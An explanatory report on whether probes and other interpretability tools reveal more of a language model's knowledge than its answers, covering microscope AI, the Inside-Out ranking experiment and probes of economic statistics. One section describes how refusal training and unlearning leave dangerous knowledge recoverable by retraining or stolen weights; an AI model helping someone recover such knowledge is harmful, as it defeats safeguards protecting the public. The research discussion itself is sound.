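# How usable knowledge read from a model's internals is, compared with its stated answers

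## Two ways to learn what a model knows

A large language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next in a passage. People mostly find out what a model knows by asking it questions and reading its replies. Anyone with a copy of the model can also record the numbers it computes as it runs. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how models work on the inside, has produced tools that turn some of those numbers into something a person can read. It is still an open question whether this second method yields usable knowledge that a person could not have got by asking. The answer matters for science because a model may have absorbed regularities that nobody has written down, and for security because some of what it has absorbed may be dangerous.

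A stated answer is any text the model outputs in reply to a question, including its written reasoning. Because models refuse some questions and answer others better on a later attempt than on the first, a fair comparison sets what can be read from the internals against the best elicited answer. This is the best answer anyone can obtain by prompting, repeated sampling, reasoning or further training, without looking inside the model. Hidden knowledge is information that someone can get more accurately from the internals than from the outputs. If a model refuses to discuss a virus but would discuss it after a little retraining, the refusal alone does not make its knowledge of the virus hidden.

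### From text to hidden states to an answer

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, which it passes through a series of processing stages called layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the list as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. The list encodes little more than the token at that position at the first layer, but contains a prediction of the next token by the last. The list at any one layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

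Getting the prediction out takes one more step. The model rescales the final hidden state h and multiplies it by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

The program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. A 200-token answer takes 200 rounds, and the user never sees the hidden states that each round produces at every layer.

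Researchers can read some of what happens between the prompt and the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research for general readers, describes giving Claude, the company's model, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, yet the researchers found a pattern for it partway through the model's layers. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered "6".

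The simplest tool for reading a model's internals is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the model's hidden states. A researcher trains it on hidden states from texts with known labels, such as true and false statements. The simplest probe computes a score w · h + b, where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. If the score predicts the label on new texts, the hidden states carry information about it. However, the researcher has to know what to look for, and a successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information.

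The weights w also define a direction in the space of hidden states along which some property varies. Researchers can measure how far a hidden state lies along this direction, or move the state further along it and see how the output changes.

Researchers can also look for features, which doesn't require choosing a property in advance. A single artificial neuron usually responds to several unrelated things because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features, from a very large dictionary. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, mentions a feature for "genres of music that express discontent". He reports that Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million features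 in one mid-sized commercial model, and that they suspect even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation, and it shows some of the steps between the concepts that individual features represent. In Amodei's example, someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which activates one for Austin in combination with the feature for "capital".

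### Microscope AI

The idea of training a model in order to read it, and not to use its answers at all, goes back to Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later helped to start Anthropic. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, set the idea out after long exchanges with Olah, and warned that the post was his own interpretation. (Olah confirmed in reply that it matched his views fairly well, and credited the name "microscope AI" to Nick Cammarata.)

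Olah worried that AI safety researchers had accepted too readily that future AI systems would be agents, which take actions in the world. He proposed instead to train a model only to predict some body of data, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and let people act on the findings. He used Google Translate to explain the difference between a tool and this kind of microscope. Google Translate is a tool, valued for its output. A microscope version would let people explore all the linguistic knowledge the system had to learn before it could translate, which users of the ordinary version don't get however many sentences they translate.

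The full proposal has two steps. Developers first train a predictor on the data they want to understand, and use interpretability tools to check that it is not pursuing any objective of its own. They then use the same tools to learn what it learned about the data. The first step may be harder than it sounds, because a model that can identify the best action in a situation is probably running some kind of search for good actions. The second step matters more here, and how much work it would take is largely unknown. Training strong predictors is a far better understood problem than extracting what they have learned. The approach would also suit only some kinds of work. It would not help with controlling a robot hand or making a million small decisions a day, but it might work well when a person has a few important decisions to make and plenty of time to make them.

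Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and put most of his hopes in other uses of interpretability, such as auditing models before release. But he was more confident than most of his colleagues that people could read a model's internals at all. As Hubinger relates it, Olah imagined something like decompiling a program: the result might be as long as the whole Linux kernel, but people could understand it. He also guessed that mediocre models have muddled concepts, that better models have cleaner ones, and that somewhere past human level the concepts stay clean but become alien to us. People would learn the most from a microscope at that last stage, but reading the model would also take the most effort then.

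### Knowledge in a model that nobody deploys

The safety argument for microscope AI is that a model that never acts can't cause harm by acting, but a person could still learn something harmful by reading the model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, on research by the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, describes the underlying problem in ordinary models. A leading model stores a lot of knowledge, and some of its virology would help a vaccine developer and a weapon-maker equally. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and use classifiers to screen inputs and outputs. These measures limit what a model outputs but don't remove the knowledge from it.

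In one of the experiments, the researchers removed knowledge from a trained model with an "unlearning" technique, and a little further training easily restored it. Knowledge was much harder to recover when they had confined it to a removable module during training and then deleted the module. The largest model in these tests had 5 billion parameters, and the researchers scored next-token prediction, not performance on real tasks. So a model can appear to lack knowledge that it still contains. An employee of the developer or a thief who copied the weights could recover that knowledge, and so could anyone if the weights were published.

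The recovery in that experiment came from retraining, which belongs to the best elicited answer, so it does not yet show that reading a model's internals is the source of the danger. A thief with the weights could also retrain the model and then ask it questions. An undeployed model is therefore a possible source of dangerous knowledge whether or not anyone reads its internals. It is still unsettled whether reading them yields more than removing the model's refusals and asking well.

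### What makes a finding usable

Interpretability researchers have recently begun to ask what their findings are good for. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) defines interpretability work as actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions toward some goal outside interpretability. It defines actions as decisions that people would not otherwise have made, which excludes findings that merely confirm what someone was already going to do.

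They treat actionability as a matter of degree, with two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action. A remark that a result could inform safety research scores low, and an exact specification with implementation details scores high. Validation is how well the evidence supports the action, ranging from an untested suggestion to a systematic evaluation of the outcome. Work can score high on one and low on the other, as with some proposals for checking scientific models, which are concrete but untested. Early work on circuits scores low on both, in their judgement, though it gave later researchers something to build on. Methods for editing particular facts inside a model score high on both.

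Actionability also depends on who is supposed to act, so an explanation can be faithful to the model and still be useless to the person who receives it. A developer can use a list of the training examples that caused a fault. A radiologist needs to know whether an AI diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, and a map of pixels doesn't help with that. Orgad and colleagues give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of a finding that is of little help even to a developer looking for a bug. They also want researchers to measure any benefit against simpler methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, which often steer a model's behaviour better than interpretability tools do.

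Most of their examples concern people who want to improve or supervise a model, but the definition needs little change to cover someone who wants to learn chemistry or chess from one. Actionability is then the degree to which a finding lets a given person make a concrete decision or carry out a task that they otherwise could not.

It has no way to describe how much of a task a finding covers, so this report uses the five grades below. They were made for this comparison and are not an established scale. The example is a potter who wants a particular glaze.

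| Grade | What the potter gets | What the potter must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a topic | This hidden state has to do with kilns and glazes | Practically everything, including the right question |
| Recognising a right answer | Of these four firing temperatures, the third is correct | The four candidates |
| Producing a value | The temperature itself, with no candidates given | An understanding of what the number is for |
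| Giving a procedure | The whole firing schedule, in order, with heating and cooling rates | Equipment, materials and a practised eye |
| Having the skill to carry it out | Pots that come out right | Nothing |

Someone who can recognise the right answer can sometimes produce it easily. With four candidates, the potter can try them all. But if a procedure has ten steps with five options each, there are 5¹⁰ possible procedures, almost ten million, and a tool that can only pass or fail a complete procedure leaves the potter to search through them. A tool that can check each step separately needs at most fifty checks. A good recogniser may therefore be nearly as useful as a recipe or almost useless, depending on whether the reader can break the problem into parts and list sensible candidates.

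A higher grade also doesn't always help a given person more. A master potter who lacks one temperature needs only that value, while a beginner with the full firing schedule may still crack every pot. Unlike the other grades, which describe a readout, the last grade describes a person.

### Usable knowledge or fragments

One reason to expect a lot from reading a model's internals is that little of its activity ends up in words. Anthropic estimates that Claude can readily report on less than a tenth of its processing. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and, within that reportable part, replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, Claude's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The knowledge Claude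 uses to write Spanish is evidently somewhere the swap did not reach. That knowledge is very close to what Olah wanted from Google Translate, and it is hard to think of a question that would bring it all out. Scientific models strengthen the case. Amodei notes that AI predicts DNA and protein sequences from patterns that people struggle to understand, and that interpretability has begun to make some of them intelligible.

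The best evidence for the other side comes from the same research. When the researchers deleted the reportable part, Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and pulled facts out of passages about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The reasoning that might assemble a plan therefore seems to depend on the part that the model can put into words, so a good question could reveal it. Much of the remainder looks like grammar and practised routine, which resembles tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by practice and find hard to write down. This evidence is only suggestive, because the deletion removed only what the researchers' tool could find. They describe the tool as approximate and incomplete, and its basic form misses any concept that takes more than one token to name.

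The tool behind these experiments gives the reader a ranked list of single words. A sparse autoencoder gives labeled features. Researchers have so far traced only a small number of circuits, largely by hand. Amodei, an optimist about the field, imagines having identified every concept and circuit in a model and still asks "So what?", because a gap remains between the theory and practical use.

Closing that gap with microscope AI requires a rare combination of skills. An interpretability researcher who finds a strange feature in a protein model cannot easily tell whether it is a discovery or an artefact, while a biologist could tell but would not know how to find the feature. AI systems already write the labels for features, and they may well take over more of the work of combining these fragments into working instructions. But a second model capable of that might have been able to write the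 instructions without the fragments.

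## Recognising right answers that the model does not give

A probe requires little of this assembly because it outputs a single number. If it is trained on questions paired with proposed answers, that number can estimate how likely an answer is to be right. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used such a probe to test whether language models hold more facts than they give in their answers. Much of the later work on hidden knowledge builds on the paper's definition or disputes its result.

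### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

One reply is weak evidence of what a model knows. It can change with the wording of the question or the luck of the sampling, and a model may output a wrong name while giving the right one almost the same probability. Gekhman and colleagues therefore score a whole list of candidate answers. They form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate, and count how often the correct one gets the higher score:

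K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct-incorrect pairs)

K is 1 when every correct candidate outranks every incorrect one, and about 0.5 when the scores are random. A tie counts as a failure. The full definition averages K over all phrasings of a question, but the experiment used one phrasing per fact to save computing time. A stricter version, K*, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 otherwise.

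K depends on the method that produces the scores, so one model can have several values of K for the same fact. External methods use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. Internal methods can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method beats every external one on average:

mean K (internal) > highest mean K (external) + Δ

Here Δ is a margin large enough to rule out chance differences. The researchers could not test every way of using a model's outputs, so they tested three. The first was the probability that the model would generate the candidate answer. The second adjusted that probability for length, because the probability of a longer answer is a product of more numbers below one. For the third, they showed the model each candidate, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability that it would answer "correct".

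### The experiment

The three models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) are publicly downloadable and have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each answered about 1,700 questions of four kinds: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. The answers are hard to guess and unambiguous. The researchers avoided questions such as where someone was born, because a city and a country could both be right.

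For each question, the researchers took the model's default reply, which uses the most probable token at each step, and sampled 1,000 more. A larger model from another family marked the answers against the dataset's reference answer. On 64% of questions, the reference answer was missing from the samples, so the researchers added it by hand. They dropped the roughly 8% of questions on which every sample was right, because these gave no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare.

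The internal method was a linear probe on the hidden states the model computes as it processes a question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained it on 2,000 other questions, 500 of each kind, all of which the model had answered correctly. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one that the same model gave to the same question at a much more random setting, so that the probe could not succeed just by learning which questions the model tends to get right. They also removed training questions that overlapped with the test facts, so that the probe could not learn the test answers from its training labels.

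One of the test questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's list had six candidate answers, two of them correct, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Probability of a "correct" verdict | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
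| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

By answer probability, "Volvo" wins three of its four pairs, losing only to "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" loses all four, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length lowers K to 2/8 because "BMW Group" moves just ahead of "Volvo". When the researchers asked Gemma to judge the candidates, "Volvo Buses" beat three wrong answers and tied with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" beat two, so K was 5/8. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, for a K of 8/8.

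Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. It did produce "Volvo", perhaps only because the word is in the question. Someone who read the probe scores as probabilities would reject both correct answers, since even "Volvo Buses" scores below one half. Only the order of the scores is useful, and "Volvo" scores very slightly higher than "BMW Group".

### How large the gap is

The probe had a higher average K than any external method for every model and every kind of question, and all twelve differences were statistically significant. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external method's in relative terms (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

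Asking the model to judge a candidate answer was the best external method in all twelve comparisons. Llama's gap is small because of this method, and would be considerably larger against the other two. So a person without access to a model's hidden states can still find some of the facts it fails to produce, by giving it a list of candidate answers and asking it to check each one.

The rest of the gap is hidden knowledge only if better elicitation would not close it. The best elicited answer allows for reasoning and further training, and these models had neither. Gekhman and colleagues did not optimise the prompts for answering, and they acknowledge that a carefully written one might do significantly better. Their probe also learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the model had no labelled examples to help it judge its own candidate answers. A fairer comparison would be with the same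 model after fine-tuning on the same examples to output "correct" or "incorrect". The 40% is therefore the probe's advantage over fairly ordinary questioning and may overstate its advantage over the best elicited answer.

On 56% of the questions, all the sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure is 7.2% when counting only questions where no sampled answer was correct in any wording and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Luck can't account for much of this. Going by the paper's counts, the lists for the marriage questions averaged more than 200 different candidates, so a random order would put the right one first less than once in 200 tries.

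### What a reader can do with a ranking

The probe can recognise a right answer only when it is given candidates to score, so it returns no answer to the Volvo question alone. The easiest way to get candidates is to sample them from the model itself. Gekhman and colleagues measured the gain from sampling 1,000 answers and taking the one that the probe ranks first.

| Method of choosing an answer | Average accuracy |
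|---|---|
| A random sample | 13.3% |
| The model's default reply | 21.2% |
| The most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| The sample with the highest answer probability | 22.3% |
| The sample that the probe ranks first | 23.7% |
| The candidate that the probe ranks first, after adding the reference answer | 32.0% |
| The choice of a perfect judge among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe raises accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. Choosing the sample with the highest answer probability, without the probe, achieves nearly half of that gain. Adding the reference answer to the list raises accuracy by another 8.3 points, to 32.0%, largely on questions where the model never gave the answer that the probe could recognise. The largest gain therefore requires someone to supply the right candidate, though they need not know which candidate is right.

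Some readers may well have a list of possible answers already. An investigator might have a list of suspects, an engineer might have a catalogue of every firm that makes buses, and the potter has four possible firing temperatures. For other questions, such as whom someone married, the list is too long to use because it would include about eight billion people.

Even when K is high, the probe can also rank a wrong answer first if the list is long. Suppose a list contains one right answer and 100 wrong ones, and K is 0.99. One wrong answer still outranks the right one, so a reader who takes the top candidate gets a wrong answer. With 1,000 equally difficult wrong answers and the same K, ten would outrank the right one. The ranking would still save a great deal of work for a reader who can check the top ten or twenty candidates in some other way, but not for one who has to act on the first.

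The last two rows of the table show that the probe is far from a reliable judge. Choosing among the model's own samples, a perfect judge would score 44.3%, and the probe achieves only about a tenth of the possible improvement over the default reply. Some of the right samples may have been lucky guesses, in which case there was no knowledge for the probe to find. With the reference answer added, every list contains a right answer, so a perfect judge would score 100%. The probe scores 32.0%, which means it ranks a wrong candidate first on more than two thirds of the questions. When a list contains no right answer, the probe still ranks some candidate first, and the reader has no obvious way to tell these cases from the successes.

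Setting up this method requires the model's weights and a set of questions of the same kind with known answers. About 250 questions of each kind worked almost as well as 500. That is not many for questions about marriages or record labels, but it may be a lot in a field where few people know any of the answers.

### Whether the probe detects truth

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones may be detecting something that only correlates with being right. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, regardless of whether what it recalls is true.

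In one example, a model completes "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which is correct. It may also complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong, because Obama and Chicago so often appear together in its training text. Both completions use a real association with Obama. When the subject is obscure, the model has no such association and produces a plausible city.

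To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the position where the model predicts its answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as associated with the subject. Of 12,293 answers from Llama-3-8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were other errors.

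Probes were then trained to tell correct answers from errors and scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen error. Random guessing gives 0.5. A probe on the last token's hidden state reached 0.93 for errors without an association but only 0.69 for associated errors. For Mistral-7B the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. The lower scores matter to anyone relying on a probe, because associated errors are most common on well-known subjects. They made up 14% of answers about the most popular group and 1% of those about the least popular.

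The objection is weaker against K than against most probing results. AUROC in this experiment compares answers to different questions, so a probe can score well by separating subjects the model has learned about, such as Obama, from those it hasn't. K compares answers to the same question, which keeps the subject constant. The wrong candidates in *Inside-Out* also came from the models, and some look like associated errors. For example, BMW does make a B58, but the probe still ranked "BMW" below both Volvo answers.

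But holding the question constant doesn't remove the problem entirely. A right answer may be more strongly associated with the subject than the wrong candidates are, and a probe that measured the strength of that association would then get a high K without detecting truth. A direct test would compute K using only wrong candidates that are as strongly associated with the subject as the right answer is. Although 0.69 is far from reliable, it is well above the 0.49 that the answer's own probability achieves on the same associated errors, so the hidden states do seem to contain some information about truth that the answer probability lacks.

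A second difficulty is that a probe may not work on material unlike its training set. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated an earlier experiment in which a small neural network classified statements as true or false from a model's hidden states. The statements came from templates, and many of the false ones were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". They reproduced the earlier result. Using the best layer of Llama 2-7b, the classifier was about 83% accurate on topics absent from the training set. Accuracy fell to 77% when they replaced the false statements with ones that were plausible to the model.

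They also tested sentences that the models had written in answer to trivia questions. Average accuracy was only 56% to 59% for most layers of the two models, compared with about 50% for guessing. They had chosen questions that a model answered correctly in about half of ten attempts, which are hard cases but also the ones in which a user most needs help.

*Inside-Out* avoided this difficulty by training and testing its probe on the same four kinds of question, about marriages, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe may therefore be good at judging answers to those questions without being a general detector of truth. Readers with a new kind of question will probably need to collect new labelled examples, because a published probe may not work on it.

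The wording of the answers may help a probe too. In *Inside-Out*, the correct training answers matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled with high randomness, which can produce odd text. The probe could have learned, in part, to prefer tidy names, such as the reference answers that the researchers added by hand. Tidiness can't fully explain the results, because "BMW" is as tidy as "Volvo Buses", but a classifier given only the text of each candidate would have been a useful comparison.

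Probes have also done poorly in such comparisons elsewhere. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write conclusions to logic problems. For a model with 4 billion parameters, a classifier that saw ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted which conclusions were correct with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which can be recognised from the text alone.

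*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a small test of the task in the accuracy table, choosing among a model's own samples. A probe choosing among four answers picked a correct one for 34 of 39 questions, where random choice would average 23. But for 26 of those questions, any readable answer was correct. Once all the answers were readable, the probe was right on 27 of 32 questions, a selector that used only surface features was right on 24, and random choice would average 20.7. That sample is too small to show that the probe beats the surface features.

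### Larger models and models that reason

Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are small by 2026 standards, and nobody seems to have directly repeated the K experiment on a much larger model or on one that reasons before it answers. The available evidence on scale comes from other tests, and most of it suggests that the gap is smaller in larger models.

Villuri and colleagues asked models whether a given conclusion followed from a set of premises. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, although half the conclusions did not follow. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" alone gave an AUROC of 0.887. The "yes" score was always higher, but usually by more when the conclusion was valid.

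Shifting the cut-off between "yes" and "no" by a fixed amount raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Including four worked examples in the prompt had almost exactly the same effect, and extended reasoning raised accuracy to 90%, matching the probe. The probe's advantage over the yes-no scores fell from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models grew to 8 billion parameters.

A bad cut-off cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K uses only the order of the scores and the external methods already have access to token probabilities. But in the logic test, which used a model about the same size as Gemma and the same kind of external score, the probe could add almost nothing. The difference in task is the most likely reason, since the logic prompt contains everything the model needs, while a question about a record label requires it to retrieve an obscure fact from its weights.

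*LUMOS* (2026), which studies knowledge from training data, gives rougher evidence about facts. It compares rankings on a linear probe with rankings on answering accuracy. For web material that the models had seen in training, the probe ranking was 18 places better than the accuracy ranking at 7 billion parameters and 13 places better at 13 billion. At 32 billion, on academic material, the accuracy ranking was first and the probe ranking 23rd. This trend is consistent with larger models expressing more of what they have stored, but the change of material makes the sizes harder to compare, and ranks don't show how much knowledge either method recovers.

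Reasoning may matter more than size. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested the same four kinds of question, and a second set of factual questions, on three models whose reasoning they could switch on or off. The models were Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. For each question they sampled up to 100 answers and checked whether at least one was right. Every model found more right answers with reasoning on, and in one case the share nearly doubled. In many cases the advantage grew with the number of samples, which suggests that reasoning reaches answers that repeated sampling without it would hardly ever produce.

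Reasoning helps even with questions that need no working out, such as who wrote a book. Part of the benefit comes from extra computation. When the researchers replaced the smaller Gemini model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on the four kinds of question still rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. A larger part comes from recalling related facts, which makes the answer easier to retrieve. Giving the model a short list of the facts it had mentioned, leaving out any that gave away the answer, recovered most of the gain even with reasoning off. However, invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

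*Thinking to Recall* did not use probes, so it doesn't show how many of the never-sampled answers from the earlier experiment reasoning would recover. But reasoning did help models find answers of that kind. Weaker models gained the most, which also fits with hidden knowledge shrinking as models improve. Even reasoning models may know more than a simple question elicits. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that they don't do their best reasoning on factual questions by default, and that further training can improve their recall.

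David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found that a probe on the reasoning model Qwen3-8B could predict after four tokens of reasoning whether the model would solve a maths problem, with an AUROC of 0.84. The AUROC drops to 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones, so the probe partly detects difficulty. A reader could use the probe to decide which answers to distrust, but not to find the right ones.

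The most extensive test of current models did not use their internals. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, or when asked about it after the same passage. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But without reasoning, the leading models could not reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of them. To count as reliable, a model had to handle different phrasings and questions that ran in the reverse direction. With reasoning, models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not reliably give.

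Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems available only from a model's internals. Their best prompt, which supplies the passage just before the answer in an article, is of little use to someone who lacks the answer, because anyone who has that passage probably has the rest of the article. Multiple-choice questions are more practical. A model that can name the club where Oasis played their first gig may fail when asked which band played its first gig at that club. Models did worse on such reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could pick it from a list. Some of the largest models tested still recognise answers that they fail to produce, and a reader who has a list of candidates can take advantage of this by asking the model to choose.

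## Estimating numbers from hidden states, and what the reader must supply

When the answer is a number, a regression probe can output a value directly, without the list of candidates that Gekhman and colleagues had to give their probe. This is the third of the five grades. The reader must still supply labels, which are examples of the quantity whose true values the reader already has. If the probe needs many labels, or if most of its accuracy comes from them, its output may reflect the reader's own knowledge more than the model's.

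### Finishing a sentence about a county

In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) of the Bank of England tested this kind of probe on economic statistics. They wanted to know whether language models could fill gaps in such data. They collected figures for 3,142 US counties, 1,986 US listed firms, and regions of the UK, Germany and the EU. All the figures predate the end of the models' training data, so a model could in principle have memorised them.

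For each place and statistic, the researchers gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and extracted the number from its completion. They also recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Most of their results come from Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, each with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. They used layer 25 because it worked best on average, though most of the other layers they tried did nearly as well.

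Their probe is a ridge regression. It estimates a statistic as w · h + b, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (y − w · h − b)² + α Σ w²

The first sum adds up the squared errors on the training examples, where y is the true value. The second penalises large weights, and α sets how strongly. Without the penalty, a probe with 4,096 weights and a few hundred labels could match every training value exactly and still be useless on new places.

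Neighbouring counties also resemble each other, so a probe trained on half of Alabama could do well on the other half by giving roughly the Alabama average. The researchers therefore tested the probe only on counties from states that were absent from the training data. They did the same with the larger regions of the other countries.

### Common statistics and obscure ones

Buckmann and colleagues scored both methods by rank correlation, which compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true values. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B.

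| Statistic | Written answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| County population | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| County unemployment rate | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| County income per person | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| County mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| County businesses per 100,000 people | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Firm's total assets | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Firm's price-to-book ratio | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Firm's cost-to-revenue ratio | −0.03 | 0.61 |

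The written answers are slightly better for population and unemployment, which are among the most widely reported statistics. The probe's advantage tends to be largest where the written answers are least accurate. Llama wrote the exact population of many counties, especially large ones, but for more obscure statistics it kept writing the same few values. The probe's estimates are spread much more like the real figures, though they don't match exactly.

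Across the US counties and firms, the probe's average advantage was 16 points, or 0.16 on the scale in the table. The advantage was the same for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which doesn't fit the idea that hidden knowledge shrinks as models grow. If anything, the comparison put the larger model's probe at a disadvantage, because the researchers took its hidden states from a heavily compressed copy and its written answers from the full version. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the leading commercial models because their developers don't release hidden states.

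A rank correlation of 0.71 is less impressive when the goal is to estimate the figure for a single county. If the relationship is roughly linear, estimates with a correlation of r have errors about √(1 − r²) times as large as those from always guessing the average. For overdue mortgages, this ratio is 0.70 with the probe and 0.91 with the written answers. A regulator could use the probe to choose which counties to look at first, but would be unwise to quote its estimate for any one county.

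The written answers might improve if the model reasoned first. Buckmann and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from early 2025, with Qwen 2.5 32B, the ordinary model it is based on. When they asked QwQ about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, its reasoning covered the national average, the damage from Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the county's economic troubles. It used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the ordinary model. Reasoning helped a lot on the three county statistics where the ordinary model did worst, but not consistently on the others, and a probe on the ordinary model still beat both models' written answers on most statistics. Reasoning helped more with questions about marriages and record labels, perhaps because related facts can help a model recall a name but aren't enough to work out a county's mortgage arrears.

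### Fifty labels, or none

In the main test, the probe trained on about 80% of the known values, or about 2,500 labels for US counties. Hardly anyone with that many labels needs to estimate the rest, but with only 50 labels the probe still beat the model's written answers on nearly all the statistics across all five datasets.

The researchers also tried to estimate a statistic without using labels for it. They trained a small neural network on the hidden states and true values of every other statistic in a dataset, then applied it to the one they had left out. This should work if a model's hidden states encode different quantities in the same way, but the estimates were usually worse than the model's written answers. Estimates of US unemployment after training on unemployment in the UK and Europe were also worse than the written answers on average.

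Training worked better when the data also included the model's own written answers for the missing statistic, treated as true values. The network then beat those same answers almost every time, by 7.2 points on average.

A probe can learn from a model's bad answers to give better ones. Suppose the model answers 4% for two counties whose true rates are 3% and 5%. Across hundreds of counties, errors like these partly cancel, and the probe learns which hidden states tend to go with higher answers. It can then place the second county above the first. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so if the model overestimates arrears in every coastal county, the probe will learn to do so too.

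This method improves estimates of a statistic without using any true values of it, but it does need true values of other statistics for the same places. The network also works on a standardised scale with an average of zero, so a reader who wants percentages or dollars has to supply a plausible average and spread.

### From states to counties

Using county figures to train a probe that estimates county figures is somewhat circular. Buckmann and colleagues partly avoided this problem with a method they call super-resolution. They trained the probe on sentences about the 50 states and Washington, D.C., and then gave it sentences about counties. They did the same in Germany, with 38 large districts and 401 small ones, and in the EU.

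The probe beat the written answers on most statistics. A much simpler baseline, which gives every county the figure for its state, did poorly in the US but well on many of the German statistics, so there is little reason to read the model's hidden states for those. The Llama probe clearly failed on population, ranking places worse than chance, although probes on Microsoft's Phi models did not have this problem.

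Governments publish many statistics only for large areas, because a survey big enough to describe a state may include only a few people from each county. The state figures could serve as labels for estimating county figures that don't exist. This comes closer than anything else in the study to extracting unrecorded knowledge from a model.

Nobody can fully test how well the probe estimates unpublished statistics. To measure accuracy, the researchers had to use statistics with published county figures, and the model may have retained traces of those figures from training even where it could not write them out. An unpublished statistic leaves no such traces, so the probe would have to rely entirely on the model's general knowledge of each county. It might do worse, and a reader could not tell how much worse without surveying some counties.

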